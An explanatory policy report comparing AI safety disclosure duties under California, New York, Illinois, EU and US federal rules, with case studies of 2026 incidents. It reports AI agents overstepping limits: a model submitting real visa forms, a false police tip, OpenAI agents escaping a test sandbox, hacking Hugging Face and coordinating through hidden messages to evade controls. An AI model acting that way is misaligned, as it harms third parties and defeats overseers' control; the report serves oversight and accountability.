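# Disclosing AI safety findings: what developers owe the public and what they owe regulators

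## What is a safety finding, and who might be owed it?

Companies that build AI models usually learn about their dangers before anyone else, because they test the models before release, watch how people use them afterwards, and investigate when something goes wrong. A safety finding is anything a developer learns about the dangers of its model, whether from a routine test or an accident. Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer with a worrying finding can publish it, report it to a government body in confidence, or keep it until a court orders the company to hand it over.

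In one 2026 episode, Anthropic told the US government and the public about the same events roughly a day apart, and told the government more. Anthropic had instructed a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications during May and August. The department processed none of them. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), Anthropic contacted the State Department on a Thursday in October and published an account late the next day. The department learned how many applications the model had sent, and in which months. Readers of the published account learned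 of several incidents, including a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the police in Philadelphia, but got no details about the other government agencies involved.

### Five kinds of finding

Developers learn very different sorts of things about their models, and the rules treat them differently. It helps to keep five kinds apart:

- A capability test result: a developer's tests show, for instance, that a model can give real help to someone designing a biological weapon.
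- A failure of a safeguard: someone discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model answers what it should refuse.
- A near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but did not: a model sends malicious commands to a hospital's network, say, and a firewall happens to stop them.
- An accident that harmed someone: in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) had compromised the systems of the AI startup Hugging Face.
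- An internal-use assessment: a developer estimates the risk of catastrophe from the models it uses inside the company, for example to write its own code.

A capability test result or an internal-use assessment can be alarming before anything has happened, but many reporting rules apply only after an event. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes incident reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) as a reaction to a specific event that meets defined criteria. A rule built that way will not cover a bad test score. Public records have had a similar gap. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 2,000 reports, covered only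 tangible harms from AI systems already in use, not near misses, vulnerabilities or anticipated risks.

How a finding is classified also depends on the definitions used. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. Someone who counts only serious harm would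 probably call them a near miss, or perhaps not even that.

The same definition excludes jailbreaks, because the agencies don't count actions that an adversary directed the model to take. A company could therefore fully follow the guidance on control incidents without reporting a safeguard that fails every day.

People disagree most about near misses. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that governments require developers to report them, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that a broad mandate would overwhelm regulators with unimportant reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum's members have a stake in the outcome because they would have to file the reports,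 but their concern about unimportant reports could still be right.

### Who could use the information

The most obvious recipient is whoever the model has affected. A company can close a hole in its network, and a police department can discard a false tip, but only if someone tells them. The October guidance lists coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly as three separate practices, which seems sensible because the three audiences have little in common.

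Publishing a finding lets customers decide whether to keep using the model, outside researchers check the developer's claims, voters press for new rules, and other developers look for the same fault in their own systems. Kolt and colleagues argue that such outside checking would push the less cautious companies to spend more on safety. But publication also reaches people who want to do harm. A detailed, accurate account of how a model helped with a pathogen is an information hazard because spreading it could help someone cause the harm it warns about.

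A regulator can receive the dangerous details without passing them on, and can act on them in ways the public cannot. Kolt and colleagues give the example of national security experts who learn that a model has new cyber or biological capabilities and respond by proposing further tests or controls. Officials who receive reports from several companies can also look for patterns, such as repeated failures of one type of control. These benefits depend on a capable regulator. Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive reports to have secure systems, technical skill, the legal authority to act and enough independence to act impartially, and they say governments will need time and talent to get there.

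Kolt and colleagues also drew up a table of who should receive what. Details of training runs and planned uses would go only to government. Risk assessments, accidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards would go to government, other participating developers and independent experts. The general public is not listed as a recipient. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of the co-authors were on its staff, which may be why the proposal takes commercial secrecy seriously. But the proposal also shows that people can favor a great deal of disclosure without having the public in mind.

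Someone suing a developer wants a finding as evidence, because they have to show what went wrong and, often, that the company knew or should have known. As Hoefer points out, a candid incident report may set out exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. That makes it useful for preventing the next accident but equally useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor, which the company's lawyers will quickly recognize.

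Finally, investors can use a finding to judge what the company is worth and whether to hold its shares. They care about danger to the extent that it costs the company money, through lawsuits, lost customers or a forced product withdrawal. A dull security breach could therefore matter more to them than a frightening test result with no commercial consequences.

### Three senses of duty

Saying that a developer "has to" disclose a finding can mean three things. The developer may have a legal duty, with a penalty for failing to disclose. It may have promised to disclose. Or it may have a moral duty, which holds regardless of any statute or agreement.

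California's law on frontier AI is an example of a legal duty. It requires large developers to publish how they assess certain catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on September 29, 2026, is an example of a promise. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which suggests that it is not legally binding.

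The moral duty to disclose is harder to define. I think the usual argument for it is that the developer knows about a danger to other people, who could do something about it if they knew. By that argument, the duty to an affected party is strong and fairly uncontroversial. The duty to the general public is less clear, because it depends on what the public could do with the information. If the finding is an information hazard, the moral argument may well favor telling a regulator but not the public.

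A 2026 case shows how a developer can have a moral duty to disclose a finding without a clear legal one. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the company waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. No US federal law clearly required it to report the breach, and the White House accord had not yet been reached. OpenAI later apologized and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. The apology may have been public relations, but the admission makes sense as a moral one, because the Australian officials ran the portal and could have acted on an incomplete warning, and OpenAI could not act for them.

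A company can also have a legal duty to disclose something when it has little moral duty to do so on safety grounds. For example, a publicly listed company must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident that is material to them, even if the incident endangered nobody.

Governments sometimes blur the categories. After Anthropic reported the visa applications, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and that this was "not optional". They also told Anthropic that they expected full transparency to the public and the affected entities. The statement was worded like a legal requirement, but Curi and colleagues observed that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. The task force held its first official meeting the following week, and Stan, relying on a White House account,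 reports that it discussed no new laws or rules. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes a newly adopted charter that gives the task force 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, a period that runs into February 2027.

The approach may already have softened by mid-November. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary incident reporting. Emergent is a software vendor, and its news page is weak evidence on its own. Still, it would be a mistake to treat the October statement as a settled legal duty.

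### The American starting point

No general US law requires AI developers to tell the public about dangerous model behavior before it causes concrete harm. Merken and Scarcella (2026) write in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer of September 16, that a company that sees something alarming in testing may have no clear obligation to publish it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific rule. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require reports of behavior such as attempts to evade human oversight, but at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report when their agents break out of a test and into other people's systems.

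Whether the public learns of a safety finding depends a good deal on who happens to notice or ask. During an outside lab's test run, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. GovAI finds that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers, government testers, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and the developers' own announcements. Mandatory reporting is not on that list, although some jurisdictions already have it.

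Those mandatory rules grew out of promises that leading developers made in 2023. They told the US government they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and some promised the British government early access to models for safety research. President Biden then issued an executive order that made part of this compulsory. Developers had to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then passed its own law, New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect at the beginning of 2027, and the European Union's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers have continued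 to make voluntary commitments alongside these laws. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share certain safety information with one another, and the White House accord followed a year and a half later.

### Publication, reporting and discovery

Developers normally publish safety findings on their own initiative. They often do so when they release a model, in a system card that gives their account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and they may also publish after an incident. Some state laws now require certain documents, but otherwise the company chooses when to publish and how much detail to include. Anyone can read the result, including competitors, journalists and criminals.

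Regulatory reporting starts when an event meets a legal definition. The company then has a fixed period to notify the authority, generally counted from when it discovers the event. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July 2026, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard from the company in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report, and no deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened that part of it. The public may never see the report that officials receive. A developer can also brief officials informally without a triggering event, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less this way if they expect to be penalized for it.

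Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over evidence. Somebody has to sue first, so it often comes months or years after the event. Opposing lawyers can obtain internal messages and test results that the company never intended to show anyone. But a judge can issue a protective order limiting who else may see or use the material, and the public often has to wait for whatever appears in court filings or at trial.

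## What must a developer publish, and what must it tell a regulator?

California was the first American state to require both publication and reporting to the government in one law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. The largest developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out their rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and a transparency report whenever they release a new model. They must also report certain incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks they see in using their own models inside the company. The public has no right to see the incident reports or the summaries. New York and Illinois have copied most of these rules. The European Union's regulator receives far more information than any American state does, though the European public may receive less.

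| Regime | Duty to the public | Duty to the regulator | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Framework; transparency report at each release | Incident reports; internal-use summaries about every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | As in California, plus anything the state adds by rule | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
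| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, plus a redacted audit report each year | As in California, plus the redacted audit report | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| EU Code of Practice (a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act) | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, "as necessary" | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
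| US federal framework (voluntary) | None | None; companies may give early access to models | None published |

### What California requires in public

The framework must cover ten topics, which AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), sets out in full. They include how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it manages the danger from models it uses internally, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere). The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

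The Legislature did not say how good a framework has to be. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a "very light-touch approach" in which developers only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably comply with a fairly thin document. But a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, the same maximum as for not publishing one. So if a company promises in its framework to warn the government when a model reaches a certain level of danger, the state attorney general could presumably enforce that promise.

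Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release the model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. They can put all this in the system card that many already publish. SB 53 sets no minimum length for the summaries.

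Releasing a model triggers the duty to publish the report, and the statute defines release as making the model available to a third party. Lending it to an outside lab for testing doesn't count as release. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it, however capable the model is.

Developers may remove passages from these documents when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. They don't have to send the original to anyone, so California officials see only the published version unless they obtain the original some other way, for example by suing.

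SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it should cover blog posts and interviews too. A developer has a defense if it spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The ban does little to bring new findings into the open, because a company that keeps quiet about a bad test result usually hasn't made a statement. It matters more once the company has said something reassuring.

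### What California receives in confidence

The reporting duty depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A frontier model gets out of control and causes death or bodily injury.
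- A model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Because of the oversight condition, the Institute for Law & AI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the definition, no matter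 how large it is.

Apart from deception by the model, then, an event has to cause harm before anyone must report it. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California unless harm followed. Lawmakers added some of these limits late in the process. According to the committee's analysis, they restricted certain incident categories to events that result in harm as one of the changes made to answer the bill's opponents.

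A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an authority suited to the emergency, such as the police, within 24 hours. The ordinary report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers file through an online portal. Members of the public can also use it to submit confidential reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

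Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill included these assessments in its public disclosure requirements, but the September 2025 amendments replaced that with confidential summaries. A company often uses its newest model internally before releasing it, so the amendments removed the only account of such models that developers would have had to publish.

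SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from protected employees from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government documents. The Legislature wrote in the statute that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may share incident reports and employee reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The statute does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may share, and within Cal OES only staff with a specific need to know may see them. SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the people affected by an incident, or other developers whose models may have the same fault.

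The public may eventually see an annual report that Cal OES sends to the Legislature and the governor, with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due January 1, 2027, according to a state register entry, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Anonymizing will be difficult. With only a handful of companies under the law, almost any useful description of an incident could reveal which one was involved, so the report may contain very little information.

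SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain concerns. These employees may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. California's general labor law protects all employees who report violations to the government, including violations of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI notes that contractors, whom companies often use for safety testing, get no such protection. It finds the $10,000 maximum fine for retaliation very low for companies of this size, though employees can also sue for damages. SB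 53 creates no protection for employees who take the same findings to a journalist.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in 2025 and then rewrote it to match California's law. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

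New York's best-known difference from California is its deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours instead of 15 days. The reporting period also starts sooner. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it runs from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has, so a company can't delay the report by keeping its internal investigation open. But New York defines an incident the same way California does, so it will receive faster reports about an equally small set of events.

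New York's rulemaking power could matter more in the long run. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, and it expressly lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as for information after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore require developers to publish accounts of incidents without a new statute. California's law gives Cal OES no comparable power.

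A developer needs the same office's agreement to send internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly. The office may share those summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. Each repeat violation can bring a penalty of up to $3 million. The RAISE Act has no employee protections of its own, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, that law already covers reports of danger to public health and safety, without California's 50-person threshold.

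Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. It has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as New York's act, but reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later, as does the law's most distinctive requirement, an annual independent audit of each large developer. (SB 53 once had an audit requirement starting in 2030, but California lawmakers dropped it.) Illinois also has employee protections much like California's.

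The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it has published and other material the audit reasonably needs. It may require the auditor to read documents on site and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

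The act is clear about what then becomes public. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and also a copy of the report itself, "with appropriate redactions". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, read the provision the same way. (Their comparison with New York is less reliable: it mentions a $100 million computing-cost test and a 100-person harm threshold, neither of which is in the amended RAISE Act.)

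The state gets no more of the audit report than the public does. The developer sends officials the redacted copy, and the redactions still apply if officials ask for access to the report. No developer has to give the state an unredacted report, yet the Illinois General Assembly exempted any in the state's possession from public-records requests, so it must have thought that officials might obtain one. The audit is a rare case in which developers owe the public and the regulator nearly the same disclosure, because Illinois required little disclosure to the regulator.

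### What the EU's regulator gets

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that don't must show compliance another way. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and ordering recalls, began on August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

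Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the main document is the Model Report. Signatories give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most capable models, and it covers much more than a transparency report. The developer must describe its safeguards and their limitations, its security measures, and its plans for the model over the next six months. It must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements permit. The AI Office can ask for a large random sample of the model's inputs and outputs from a test, so that officials can judge the evidence for themselves.

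Signatories must provide all of this without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, and the Code lists near misses as one possible reason. Its most capable models generally need an updated report every six months even without such a reason.

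The incident rules are broader than the American ones, too. An initial report is due within:

- Two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights.
- Ten days for a death.
- Fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

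An attack on infrastructure or a network may still be spreading when officials hear of it, which may be why it has a shorter reporting deadline than a death. In every case the deadline runs from when the company learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. A single death counts, whereas some of California's definitions require a threat to more than 50 people. Stolen weights count even if nobody gets hurt. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. California's statute allows a developer to amend its report if it learns more, but doesn't require it to.

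The public gets much less. Signatories commit to publishing summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "as necessary". According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, this means publishing high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks, with an exemption for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The wording leaves a company a good deal of room to argue that a summary isn't needed. SB 53, by contrast, requires the transparency report at every release of a new frontier model.

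Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in applying the Act, including trade secrets. A recital in the Code, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, confirms that Article 78 applies to whatever signatories send to the AI Office. Europeans may therefore learn more about a model's risks from the web page a developer publishes to comply with California law than from anything the EU requires.

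A regulator with too few specialists could receive a candid, unredacted Model Report and still fail to notice what was wrong. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also complained that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

### The federal framework

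The US government has no equivalent of either system. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in *Lawfare*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

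Officials with early access to a model may discover a danger themselves. But unlike a report, access doesn't necessarily tell them what the developer already knows, and 30 days isn't long to find it. Outsiders also can't easily tell what companies have agreed to. In November 2026 *The Information* reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration would not release information about the framework. State incident reports are confidential too, but anyone can read the rules that govern them.

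Federal action could change what the states receive. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its incident-reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so Cal OES might receive no reports directly. New York would require copies of the reports. Illinois would also require the federal rule to include comparable independent audits. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that both the California and New York laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration's campaign against state regulation of AI.

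### Which companies and models the rules cover

All three state laws use the amount of computing in training to decide which developers they cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models. Only the large ones must publish frameworks, summarize their risk assessments and report on internal use. The main civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident from Cal OES would break SB 53 without facing a fine under it.

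Very few companies qualify. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. By July, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies the Illinois law would cover.

Anthropic has since cast doubt on how many of its models the laws cover. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

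Kaplan's figure and the legal threshold are comparable only if they count the same things. The state laws add up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model practices tasks and learns from the scores) or other material modification. Suppose a model used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its original run and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in reinforcement learning. The total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the laws cover the model even though neither stage alone reaches the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. If a company builds a new model by modifying an older one, the older model's training counts as well. A figure that leaves out any of this could be below 10<sup>26</sup> when the legal total is above it. Kaplan was making an argument about the role of algorithmic progress, so the figure should not be treated as a finding about legal coverage.

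If the two counts do match, Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because training a single model above the threshold is enough, and "most" doesn't rule that out. But most of the year's Claude models would fall outside the duties to publish transparency reports and report incidents, which apply only to frontier models. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it. Its employee protections cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, regardless of the computing used. A safety researcher could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger that the company had no duty to report.

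The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would come under the EU's rules but not those of any of the three states. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried that the EU threshold would cover too many models. They had assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would be subject to these duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon pass the threshold. Rules can cover too few models or too many because they use computing power as a stand-in for danger. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability, so the American threshold gradually stops covering the models that lawmakers had in mind.

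For now, only the developer can say with confidence whether its model is covered by California's definitions. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027 and every year afterwards, partly to develop a test that people outside the company can verify. Only the Legislature can act on those recommendations.

### An example: a dangerous result before release

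Suppose a large frontier developer is testing an unreleased model. Training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and some staff already use the model for research. Testers discover that it can give expert-level help to someone trying to produce a dangerous pathogen, though nobody has misused it.

The developer would not have to send California an incident report, because the finding has harmed nobody and the model hasn't deceived its developer. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. More generally, according to the Institute for Law & AI, SB 53 does not require companies to tell Cal OES about a specific and substantial danger to public health.

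The quarterly summary of internal-use assessments is more promising. If the company assesses the risk that an employee might misuse the model, or that someone might steal it from the company's servers, the summary should include the pathogen result. Cal OES would then receive the summary, but not the test data, within about three months, or later if the company has specified a longer schedule. But the company might classify the test as preparation for release rather than an assessment of internal use, and could then argue that it has nothing to send.

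The public would learn nothing unless the company released the model. The transparency report would then have to summarize the risk assessment and its result, though the company could redact the name of the pathogen and the kind of help the model gave. In the meantime, the company could not publicly claim that its models pose no such risk unless it had good-faith and reasonable grounds. A member of the safety team who thought the danger was specific and substantial could tell the attorney general or a federal authority with legal protection. If the company had promised in its framework to notify someone at this point, it would also have to do that.

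Much the same would happen in New York once its act takes effect, except that the office there would have to approve any schedule slower than quarterly and could share the summary with other agencies, such as the health department. In Illinois, the auditor might see the result from 2028, but would be checking whether the developer had complied with the law, not whether the model was safe. If the company had followed its own framework, the published audit report might not mention the pathogen.

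In the EU the result isn't a serious incident either. If the developer has signed the Code and releases the model in Europe, it must send the AI Office the full Model Report by the release date, or within the 15-business-day extension. Officials could then read the detailed risk assessment and an account of the safeguards and their weaknesses. Before release they could ask to see the company's descriptions of its tests, but they would have to know there was something worth asking about. They might get a hint from the developer's reports on its existing models, which must describe in general terms how its more advanced models may differ in capability. The European public would get a summary if one was necessary.

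No published federal rule would require the developer to report the finding to the U.S. government. The developer could report it voluntarily, or give government testers access before release and let them find the problem themselves.

The result might also alarm the developer so much that it decides never to release the model but keeps using it internally. It would then owe no transparency report or Model Report, only the confidential internal-use summaries, which might never mention the pathogen.

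## Who was told when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped a test environment that should have kept them off the internet, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Most of the agents ran on a model used only for internal research, so OpenAI would never have had to publish a transparency report on it.

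### Who learned what, and when

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. The news came out in stages:

- July 16: Hugging Face, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in. The company didn't know which model was behind the attack. It had already told law enforcement.
- July 17: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer checking whether the breach had affected its own data.
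- July 20: While following up a security alert from the day before, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved.
- July 21: OpenAI (2026) published a preliminary account.
- July 28: OpenAI added that the agents had also entered four accounts at four other services. It explained that the second model, which it had first called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never planned to release.
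- August 5: OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had coordinated through a secret message board, according to Fortune (2026).
- August 26: OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The research nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a 91-page review the same day.

The dates of the contacts between the two companies come from OpenAI's technical report, which the outside reviewers did not try to confirm.

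The public knows much less about what officials heard. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it doesn't name any of them. GovAI reports that OpenAI had also notified EU authorities by September 18. That notice may have been mandatory, since the EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The notice is confidential, so outsiders can't easily check what OpenAI wrote or whether it met the five-day deadline.

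OpenAI had warnings well before July. Its technical report describes agents in training runs leaving messages for one another in May through an internal service that supplied them with software. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of this activity and found that agents had internet access they should not have had. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, told its vendor about the flaw on July 6, and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents reached the internet again on July 8.

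OpenAI told the vendor about the software flaw within about a day, as security teams routinely do. No comparable routine existed for the more worrying finding that agents were getting around their restrictions and talking to one another. According to the technical report, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI told the public about the May activity on August 5, about ten weeks after its staff noticed it.

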